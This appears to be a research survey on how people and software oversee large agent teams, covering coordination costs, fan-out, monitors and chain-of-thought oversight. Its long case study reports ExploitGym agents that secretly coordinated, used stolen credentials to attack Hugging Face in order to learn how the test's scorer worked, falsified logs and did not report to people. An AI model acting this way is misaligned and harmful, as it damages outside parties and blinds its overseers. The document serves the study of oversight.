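Whether coordination helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a "coordination tax", meaning that a single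 agent has its whole history available, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide at best.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents than with 10, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini-2.5-Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%, apparently because agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work in time. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports that its system scaled better, with coordination taking less than 10% of computing time for up to 500 agents. With more than 500 agents, reaching agreement took up most of the running time, and people sometimes had to step in to break deadlocks.

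Very large teams seem to manage by sharing little. OpenAI's 10,000 agents sent an average of 270 messages each during their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about one every 20 minutes. If each agent had reported to all the others every 30 seconds, the team would have sent 3.3 million messages a second instead of eight or nine. At 500 tokens a message, one model could have read all the messages they sent, at roughly 4,000 tokens a second, but it would have seen only what the agents chose to share with each other.

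## Could a person use the full picture if it were delivered?

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) believed the full coordination state would be too complex and too dynamic for a person to follow. They didn't test this, but if the state arrives as text, simple arithmetic is almost enough to show that a person couldn't keep up. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts an average adult's reading speed at about 5.3 tokens a second and a single coding agent's writing speed at 34 to 47. If each agent in a team sends only a 20-token status every 30 seconds, a person who reads without pause can keep up with eight agents. Eighty agents would send ten times as much as that person can read, and 1,200 would send 150 times as much. The hierarchy of summaries described earlier cut the top observer's reading to 200 tokens a second, but that is still nearly 40 times what a person can read.

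The state can be shown as a picture instead of text, though. On a map, a person can see at a glance where a hundred drones are and that none of them has gone to the eastern edge of town. Drawing which drones depend on the same truck is much harder.

An overseer also doesn't need the full picture. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer must have: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the right intentions. Their knowledge can have gaps, as long as they can recognize a risk and know what would reduce it. Accordingly, much of the relevant research measures how many robots or agents one person can direct, rather than how much of a team's state a person can hold in mind.

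### How many robots one person can run

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people work with robots, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

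Suppose a drone can search for four minutes before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 30 seconds. While it searches, the person has time to instruct 240/30 = 8 other drones, so the fan-out is 9. If better software lets each drone work alone for eight minutes, the fan-out rises to 17. For one person to run 1,200 drones this way, each would have to work alone for about ten hours.

These figures are upper limits. They include no time for a person to recall what a drone was doing, and they can be reached only if no two drones need help at once. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2018 paper on people working with robot swarms, notes that interruptions and frequent switching between tasks add to a person's workload.

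The formula also works only for independent robots, because it assumes that each robot's neglect time and interaction time are fixed, whatever the others are doing. This is roughly right for drones searching separate streets but wrong for three crews that share a truck, since a new instruction to one crew may force the person to change the plans of the other two.

### When the robots depend on one another

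Michael Lewis, Andreas Kolling and colleagues classify commands by how a person's effort grows with the number of robots. Effort stays constant if one command is enough for a group of any size. It grows linearly if the person directs independent robots one by one. It grows faster than linearly if the person has to coordinate the robots' actions, for example when several must push the same box.

Extending the drone example shows how much this matters. Suppose the person still needs 30 seconds to give a drone its instructions, plus 5 seconds to check them against the instructions of each other drone. With five drones, each interaction takes 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 seconds, so a drone waits 200 seconds while the person deals with the other four. The person can keep up, because a drone can work alone for four minutes. With six drones, each interaction takes 55 seconds and the wait grows to 275 seconds,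 which is longer than four minutes.

| Time each drone can work alone | Independent drones | Drones that need checking against each other |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 | 5 |
| 8 minutes | 17 | 8 |
| 10 hours | 1,201 | 82 |

The five-second figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the team's size, so for large teams, making each drone four times as self-sufficient lets one person coordinate only about twice as many. Making agents more capable therefore helps much less when a person has to coordinate them than when the person only assigns them separate jobs.

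Constant-effort commands avoid this problem. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a person marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots spread out to cover them without further direction. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) cites experiments with such methods in which neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with the size of the swarm.

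But a command of this kind can't settle every coordination problem. Telling a whole fire team to concentrate on the east side doesn't decide which of three crews gets the truck. Either the team decides that itself, or the person has to deal with those particular crews. Directing subgroups is a compromise, but the person's effort still grows at least in proportion to the number of subgroups, according to a survey by Kolling, Sycara, Lewis and colleagues cited in *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025).

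### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The strongest evidence that a person can supervise a large team comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final field exercise, held at an army training site in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

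The swarm of small ground vehicles and drones had to search a mock town for clues, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood for clues, enemies and explosives, and some of the enemies and explosives could disable vehicles. Two commanders took turns, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. Adams and colleagues collected data during twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because of rain. On the busiest day for a single commander, that commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over a two-hour shift.

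Every five seconds, an algorithm used heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise to estimate the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues set the visual part of the estimate to an average value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious weakness, because visual load is the part most likely to rise with the number of vehicles on display.

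The estimates averaged about 47, and 377 of the 12,181 usable ones (3.1%) reached overload. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest stretch lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders still completed their missions.

The longest stretch of overload came while the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated vehicles started. On the day of the rain, the same commander ran 80 simulated vehicles in one shift and 26 in the next. Overload made up 0.9% of the estimates with 80 vehicles and 9.5% with 26. Two shifts don't prove much, but they suggest that the number of vehicles matters less than what the commander has to do with them.

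On the busiest day, with important visitors watching, the team launched as many vehicles at once as it could, and many got in each other's way. Commanders usually waited for blocked vehicles to sort themselves out, but this one stepped in early to keep things moving. During the visit, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with under 5% afterwards. The highest estimate of the exercise came while the commander was working out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their task or been put out of action. Later that day, another overload of more than three and a half minutes came while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

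In both cases, the commander was trying to piece together the state of the team. Stress may have exaggerated these peaks, since it raises heart rate and the commander reported a lot of it that morning. Adams and colleagues think it inflated the physical part of the estimate.

For most of the exercise the commanders didn't need to know the state in such detail, because they chose tactics and left the details to software. A commander might order a survey of one building, and a program called the dispatcher would pick suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place. engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

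The commanders found the work much harder when they had to choose individual vehicles. One described being "stuck in the mud" at such times and unable to attend to anything at a higher level. They made some repairs by nudging a blocked vehicle or by stopping it and giving it another task, but they left most of the coordination among vehicles to the software. One commander said there was no real way to change the structure of the mission plan during a run. When something unexpected happened, the commanders issued extra tactics instead.

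The commanders had an easier job than an ordinary user would. Both had helped to build the system, and the team had prepared mission plans in advance. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the dispatcher. The shift with the largest swarm, 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders, who divided the team's part of the town between them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme, which split the human work into five roles. That team's commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm, and a separate engineer looked after the swarm's health.

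The OFFSET results show that one person can usefully direct a hundred machines. This doesn't contradict Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, who argued only that a person can't follow the full coordination state well enough to improve the coordination before it fails. The commanders succeeded largely because they didn't try to do that, and some of their heaviest workload came when they did. They also had to cope with stale information. One commander recalled that at one point position reports were running at least half a minute late and the team was "flying blind".

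### Supervising several language-model agents

People who use coding agents supervise far fewer of them, even though these agents can't physically collide. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 developers from their own organization who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The developers' maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who could hand small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

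The exception fits the theory, because isolated issues are the closest thing in programming to drones searching separate streets. When tasks touch the same files or one depends on another's result, the developer also has to decide their order and keep the agents from making conflicting edits.

Long and colleagues don't report how often the developers stepped in, but one who ran five or six agents at a time reported almost constantly answering their questions or trying to redirect them. That developer has reached the limit that fan-out describes. If six agents take up all of one person's time, each agent works alone for only about five times as long as the person spends dealing with it each time.

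Even with so few agents, the developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. Most of these are failures to know the coordination state of a team with three or four members. The sample was small and half were research interns, but all 14 developers had plenty of practice with parallel sessions, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

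Long and colleagues then built a tool that gives the developer a better picture. It shows which tasks depend on which, logs what each agent does, and has a dashboard that highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. With only 16 participants, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

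This is probably because a dashboard can show a developer that an agent needs help, but the developer still has to take the time to understand the agent's work before helping. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that a single user task produces roughly 3,200 words of output, which would take an average adult more than 13 minutes to read. People often skim instead. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into the code. When a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

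Giving agents more autonomy only partly solves this problem. It lengthens the neglect time and so raises the fan-out, but people also do badly when they have too little to do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander. None of the workload estimates for the OFFSET commanders fell into the range that counts as too low, but someone who supervises agents that run smoothly for ten hours at a time would probably have too little to do.

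### Where to spend attention

Foster describes agents as shifting oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, a person who never takes a break can manage 120 an hour. With a team of 80 agents, that person has 45 seconds per agent per hour. With 1,200 agents, they have three seconds, or one 30-second interaction with each agent every ten hours.

Spreading this attention evenly is a poor way to find coordination problems. Suppose two agents are unknowingly building the same thing, and their work will be wasted unless somebody steps in within ten minutes. A person who looks at randomly chosen agents for 30 seconds each can see 20 of them in that time. In a team of 80, the chance of seeing any particular agent is 25%, but the chance of seeing both agents in the pair is 6%. In a team of 1,200, the chance for one agent is 1.7%, and the chance for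 both is about 1 in 3,800. The person also has to remember the first agent's work well enough to recognize the duplication when they look at the second.

A display organized around goals could improve these odds. Zhou proposes an orchestrating agent that shows people whether each goal is on track, hides the individual steps unless they ask for them, and points out conflicts between goals. In Zhou's example, a traveller's outbound flight conflicts with an evening show. The system suggests fixes and pauses only the affected parts of the plan while the traveller decides. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users, and the system can flag a conflict only if it shows up in the conditions the system checks.

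A person can therefore supervise a large team only by setting goals, instructing whole groups, and deciding a limited number of cases that somebody or something else has picked out. Even then, there may be more cases than one person can decide, and the person's decisions may not improve the result. Following every agent and checking how its work fits with the others' is already difficult with three or four coding sessions, and a faster network or a better dashboard won't make it possible with a thousand.

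## Can software watch the team on a person's behalf?

Somebody or something has to pick out the cases that a person should decide. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) gave this job to the team itself. The main objection is that a monitor could do it instead. A monitor is a program outside the working agents that watches them and reports to people. It can read every status report without lapses in attention. If it has the plans of all three fire crews, it can detect that they are counting on the same truck.

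### Checking reports against a plan

A monitor can compare team members' reports with what it expects from their plan. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes two such monitors, one for army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and one for a handful of robots on the ground and in the air. The plan lists each member's tasks, their order and some of their expected effects. As reports arrive, the monitor alerts the person in charge if, for example, a member is late or out of position. It can also warn of problems it predicts, so in principle it can help before a failure becomes visible.

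The monitor also uses the plan to decide which events matter. A blocked road is a problem if a truck is due to use it within the hour, but otherwise it hardly matters. Without such a filter, people soon ignore the alerts. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive-care unit in which 86% of the alarms were false. Their monitors therefore estimate how valuable an alert would be to the user before raising it. They also try to avoid repeated alerts about one problem, such as a new alert each minute that a vehicle is late.

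Experts judged fewer than 10% of the monitors' alerts unwanted. This is a good result for a team of hundreds, but it doesn't measure how many problems the monitors missed.

This kind of monitor needs regular reports and a shared plan with the right details. If the plan doesn't list which vehicles each crew will need, the monitor can't find the conflict over the truck. It can still be useful when some reports are missing, because a person makes the final decision and can allow for the gaps. A missing plan is harder to work around, and OpenAI's newer agents often have no plan that a monitor could use, because they improvise how they work together.

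### Inferring plans from behaviour

Reports may also fail to arrive, because radios break and older software may have no way to send them. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) therefore had a monitor infer what each member was doing from its visible behaviour. Their main example is a simulated team of three helicopters, a scout and two attackers. The team flies to a waypoint, where the attackers land and wait while the scout goes ahead to look for the enemy. In one run, a faulty sensor kept one attacker from detecting the waypoint, so it flew on behind the scout while the other attacker landed. In another, an attacker missed the scout's radio message to join it and stayed on the ground indefinitely.

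Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of such failures from the helicopters and from a team of simulated footballers. The agents never detected the failures because they treated their teammates' silence as a sign that all was well. People watching the display usually noticed quickly because one helicopter was plainly behaving differently from the others, but these people had only three helicopters to watch.

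To do the same, the monitor keeps a library of team plans. For each member, it lists every plan that fits what the member is visibly doing. Three of the helicopters' plans look like this:

| Team plan | Scout | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly to the waypoint | in the air | in the air |
| W: wait at the waypoint | in the air, scouting ahead | on the ground |
| H: halt on orders from headquarters | on the ground | on the ground |

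Suppose an observer sees the scout in the air and both attackers on the ground. The scout could be following F or W, and each attacker could be following W or H, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The team agrees in only one, where all three follow W. In the other seven, at least two members are following different team plans, which Kaminka and Tambe count as a failure of teamwork.

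A monitor is sound if it never raises a false alarm, and complete if it never misses a failure. The observer can't be both here, because the helicopters look the same whether or not they disagree. If it raises an alarm only when every possible combination involves a disagreement, it is sound, but it will stay silent here and miss the failure if the scout did not register the waypoint and is still following F. If it raises an alarm when at least one possible combination involves a disagreement, it is complete, but it will raise one here even if all three are following W.

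Kaminka and Tambe proved that this limit applies to central monitoring in general when behaviour leaves the members' plans uncertain, but that monitoring distributed among the members can be both sound and complete. Members have an advantage because each knows its own plan. Suppose each helicopter raises an alarm only if a teammate is visibly doing something that doesn't fit the helicopter's own plan. The next table covers all eight combinations.

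| What the helicopters are really doing | Who raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| All three follow W | nobody, correctly |
| The scout still follows F, both attackers follow W | the scout, because its teammates have landed |
| The scout and one attacker follow W, the other attacker follows H | the attacker following H, because the scout is in the air |
| The scout follows W, both attackers follow H | both attackers, for the same reason |
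| The scout follows F, one or both attackers follow H | the scout and every attacker following H |

There are no false alarms, because a teammate whose behaviour doesn't fit a member's plan must be following a different one. There are no missed failures either, because at least one helicopter behaves visibly differently under any two of these plans. For example, an attacker is in the air under F and on the ground under W. Its behaviour can't fit both plans, so if one member is following F and another is following W, at least one of them will see a mismatch.

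Kaminka and Tambe found that members need to watch only key agents, which behave differently under different plans. Here the scout and one attacker are enough. A member that detects a disagreement can sometimes work out the cause. For instance, the attacker with the faulty sensor could see that its partner had landed, infer that they had reached the waypoint, and land too.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The team must be what Kaminka and Tambe call a simple team, in which all members are supposed to follow the same team plan. The plans that a monitoring member considers for a teammate must always include the one the teammate is following. Every pair of plans must have a key agent, and the other members must be able to see it.

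The guarantee also covers only disagreements. If the scout never finds an enemy and all three helicopters keep waiting, the team makes no progress, but none of them will raise an alarm. Similarly, the three fire crews all follow the agreed plan, and nothing they do reveals the conflict until one of them sends for the truck.

Language-model teams rarely meet these conditions. Agents with separate subtasks have good reason to behave differently, and an agent editing a file could be following any of many plans. But the reason for the members' advantage still applies, since an agent has information about its own intentions that an observer has to guess from its behaviour. An outside monitor could remove that advantage if it could read the agents' plans directly.

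### Monitors that read the agents' reasoning

This is partly possible with language models, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes monitors that check this reasoning and the agent's actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

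OpenAI also has a monitor that checks actions before they happen. In its auto-review mode, a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions, and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. At least for these calls, handing the decision to a person doesn't depend on the working agent's judgement.

Even a very accurate monitor can keep several people busy with false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,200 agents every 30 seconds and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks. That is 144,000 checks and about 14 false alarms an hour. If each takes a reviewer the full 30 minutes, about seven people will be working on false alarms at any given time. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces their work but lets more real problems through. Having another model do the first review also helps, though that model will make mistakes too.

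An orchestrating agent knows what tasks it assigned, which would help it monitor the team. But it mostly sees its subordinates' summaries, and in Cursor's design no single agent kept track of the whole job. An orchestrator is also part of the team, so it may not object if the whole team starts doing something its owners would not want.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened.

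According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

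The agents became quite organized. They had words for telling others to hold off or for vetoing a plan, and they divided the attack into "lanes". The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. The newcomer was in effect an orchestrator, but METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Many of the agents it directed passed work on to others. The coordination was sometimes poor. For example, one agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

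People had noticed some of the agents' activity well before the attack. The table is based on OpenAI's report.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board during training | No response given in the report |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
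| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made a shared software service fail, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began an investigation |
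| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. It learned this almost 12 days after the first message on the July board and 23 days after the June alert. Willison (2026) picks out this last step as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

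Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June the monitoring software raised an alert, and the people who received it found the message board but judged that the test could continue. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still not aware of the board or its significance.

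All three alerts from OpenAI's own tools concerned side effects of coordination, such as network activity or a failed service, not the coordination itself. The number of messages was probably not the main obstacle, since the agents posted about ten messages and files a minute over those five days, whereas OpenAI's mathematics agents later exchanged eight or nine a second. A monitor would not have needed to understand the messages, because OpenAI had planned for isolated agents, and any conversation between them was the kind of departure from the plan that Wilkins and colleagues' monitors look for.

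OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, the company mainly used such monitors for its internal coding agents, not for research tests like this one. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some expressed delight at discovering the board. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the page would have helped only if someone had responded to it differently from the staff who reviewed the June alert.

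Oversight may not have ended most of the activity, either. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, there was already much less activity on the board.

### The cost of reading the records

Working out what the agents had done was slow and expensive, even afterwards. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading at 5.3 tokens a second, the speed given earlier, would need 52 hours for each million tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, which would take a person more than two years to read without a break.

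METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. If each transcript had five million tokens, reading them all once would cost only $6,500 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. A large company could therefore afford to do this routinely. The investigation also had to work out what over a thousand agents were doing together, which took repeated searches, tracing messages from writer to reader, and checking the results.

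The AI analysts also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand but say they had to rely substantially on the AI analysts.

The records also had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognize, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A monitor that relies on logs needs logs that the agents cannot tamper with.

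OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages, while Hugging Face had the traces of an intruder on its systems. Together, the two companies had enough information to work out who was responsible, which Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge, but it became useful only when they compared notes on 20 July. A monitor that watches one company's agents can easily miss what those agents do to somebody else's systems.

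### When agents don't report

Hundreds of the agents knew about the attack and could have told people much earlier. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report.

METR describes only one agent that refused outright to take part, after concluding that the activity was malicious. For ethical reasons, another would not change or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen access. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

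The agents handed decisions to each other. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access, and the first agent complied. This is close to the process Scerri, Sycara and Tambe had in mind, because the first agent recognized that a decision should not be its own, passed it on and followed the answer. But no person was involved, and the agent that answered was probably taking part in the attack.

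The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents had no user to ask and no obvious channel for reporting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. So the incident doesn't show that agents in ordinary use would stay silent, particularly if they had clear instructions and an easy way to reach a person.

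It does show that a team can find a problem and still not bring it to a person. The 2004 argument is about whether members have the information to recognize a decision that needs a person, and it assumes that they will then hand the decision over. Kaminka and Tambe's guarantee has the same gap, because noticing a disagreement helps only if the helicopter then acts on it. Fixed rules can force some hand-overs, but only in situations that somebody foresaw. People therefore still need monitors outside the team, even though these will miss some problems.

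Suppose a team's agents hand over 80% of the problems that need a person, and an outside monitor catches 70%. If the agents and the monitor miss problems independently, 6% get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If the agents stop reporting problems, 30% get past the monitor, but without a monitor people wouldn't hear of any.

The 6% is too optimistic if the monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code but didn't make clear that the request was malicious. A follow-up analyst suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the request.

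## How can a team member tell from local information that coordination may be failing?

An agent can report a coordination problem only if it notices one, and it has to rely mostly on what happens to itself and its own tasks. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) wanted team members to use such local clues for coordination meta-reasoning, which is reasoning about whether the coordination is working. For example, a proxy is reasoning about the task when it helps a firefighter choose a route, but about the coordination when it notices that she has had nothing to do for 20 minutes while fires burn in the city.

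### Coordination tasks as roles

Suppose one large protocol, a fixed procedure built into every proxy, runs from the fire alarm to the end of the plan. It gets the members to agree on the plan, finds a driver and a searcher, spreads news and ends the work. If the fire is still burning after an hour, a proxy can tell that the procedure hasn't finished, but not which step failed. A person couldn't take over the failed step either, because the procedure isn't divided into parts that can be handed over separately.

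Scerri, Sycara and Tambe made each coordination task an explicit role, like driving a truck. For example, finding someone to search a building becomes a task with its own status and a team member responsible for it. That member can pass the task to a person while the rest of the plan continues.

In *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, Scerri, Johnson and colleagues (2002) had already applied this approach to allocating roles in a design for earthquake response. A role first goes to an obvious candidate, such as the paramedic who found an injured person, and that candidate can pass it to somebody better suited. But if the proxies detect that several roles need the same members, they can have one central point allocate all those roles. For example, if rescuers find several injured people within a few minutes, a command centre can decide which paramedic goes to whom. The paramedics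 can still swap patients afterwards if one of them lacks the right equipment.

Local information is enough here because the competing requests all go to the same recipient. A paramedic's proxy that receives four requests at once detects the conflict, even if none of the senders does. The same method would catch the conflict between the three fire crews if each had to book the truck in advance, because whoever looks after the truck would receive all three bookings.

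### Why a missed goal is a poor signal

A team's failure to reach its goal is an unreliable sign of bad coordination. Fire crews that work together perfectly will still lose a warehouse that was past saving when the alarm came in, and badly coordinated crews may save one because they have trucks to spare. By the time a team has missed its goal, it is also too late to improve the coordination.

Tests with coding agents show how hard it is to separate coordination failures from other failures. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate tasks in the same code. In 85 of the 155 cases, the obvious solutions to the two tasks clashed, although a programmer who knew about both tasks could satisfy both. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that didn't know about each other satisfied both 16% of the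 time. A single agent with both tasks, which had nobody to coordinate with, did so 62% of the time.

The pairs therefore failed in 84 of every 100 attempts and the single agent in 38. If the work that was too hard for the single agent was also too hard for the pairs, nearly half of the pairs' failures would have happened even with perfect coordination. Someone who saw only that a pair had failed could not tell whether poor coordination was the cause.

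### The three symptoms

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe had team members look for three symptoms that can appear while a plan is still running. Each symptom leads to a question with two or three answers, so a person can respond quickly. The team also needs a default in case nobody responds. The defaults below are cautious because an unreviewed decision should be easy to reverse.

| Symptom | Options | Cautious default | What a person might know |
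|---|---|---|---|
| A role that nobody can fill | continue, suspend or cancel the plan | suspend | the role is unnecessary, or help is on its way |
| A member with no task | stay or move | stay | where the next work will appear |
| A plan running longer than expected | continue or cancel | continue, up to a limit | why the plan is late |

Suppose the team has a driver and a hose crew for the fire at X but can't find anyone to search for victims. If the plan continues, the driver and crew may be stuck waiting for a searcher. Cancelling the plan frees them but gives up on the building. Suspending it also frees them and lets the team resume when a searcher becomes available, though the fire will have grown. A person might know that everyone has left the building, in which case the plan can go ahead without a search.

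A drone with no task may be surplus, or it may be in the wrong part of town. Moving it uses battery and can leave its current area uncovered, so staying is the safer default. But a person who has just heard that the wind is turning might send it east before any fire breaks out there.

Team members need an estimate of how long a plan should take so they can notice when it is late. A late plan may be nearly finished or hopeless, and the members working on it often can't tell which. Continuing preserves the work already done, but without a time limit they would stay on a hopeless plan forever. A person might know something they don't, such as that a closed road is delaying a truck and will reopen in five minutes.

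### If agents can recognize a problem, why not let them solve it?

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe admit a paradox in this approach. Agents can hand a situation over to people only if they recognize it, but if they can recognize it reliably, a programmer can often write a rule for handling it, so they don't need to hand it over.

A program can handle some of these problems without involving a person. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes long-running coding agents that resume after an interruption, repeat a step, and so deploy the same software twice. If every deployment has a fixed identifier, a program can recognize the second attempt and skip it.

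Scerri, Sycara and Tambe argue that agents should flag possible problems and let people judge whether something is wrong. Similarly, a smoke detector can go off for burnt toast or a house fire, and a person has to check which it is.

The answer is convincing where a symptom is much easier to notice than its cause. An unfilled search role looks the same whether every searcher is busy, a radio relay has failed or the role's requirements contain a mistake, and each needs a different response. Language-model teams have similar problems. In an example from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a team repeatedly failed to log in to a service because the agent that knew the required username format hadn't mentioned it and the supervising agent hadn't asked. The failed logins were easy to notice, but they didn't show why they were happening. Cemri and colleagues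 point out that when information is missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

The answer is less convincing if the person knows no more than the agent. Somebody whose only information is the message "search role unfilled" can do little but guess, and a fixed rule could choose a response faster. If people always respond to the same flag in the same way, a programmer can turn that response into a rule.

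The paradox doesn't affect decisions that need a person's authority, such as which of two burning buildings gets the only free truck. Even if a program recognizes such a choice perfectly, the reason for asking a person remains.

### The price of flagging what may be wrong

Flags that only suggest a problem will often be false alarms, especially if real problems are rare. Suppose team members make 1,000 checks, 20 of which involve a real problem. They flag 90% of those 20, but also 10% of the other 980. This produces 18 true flags and 98 false ones, so only about one flag in six is real.

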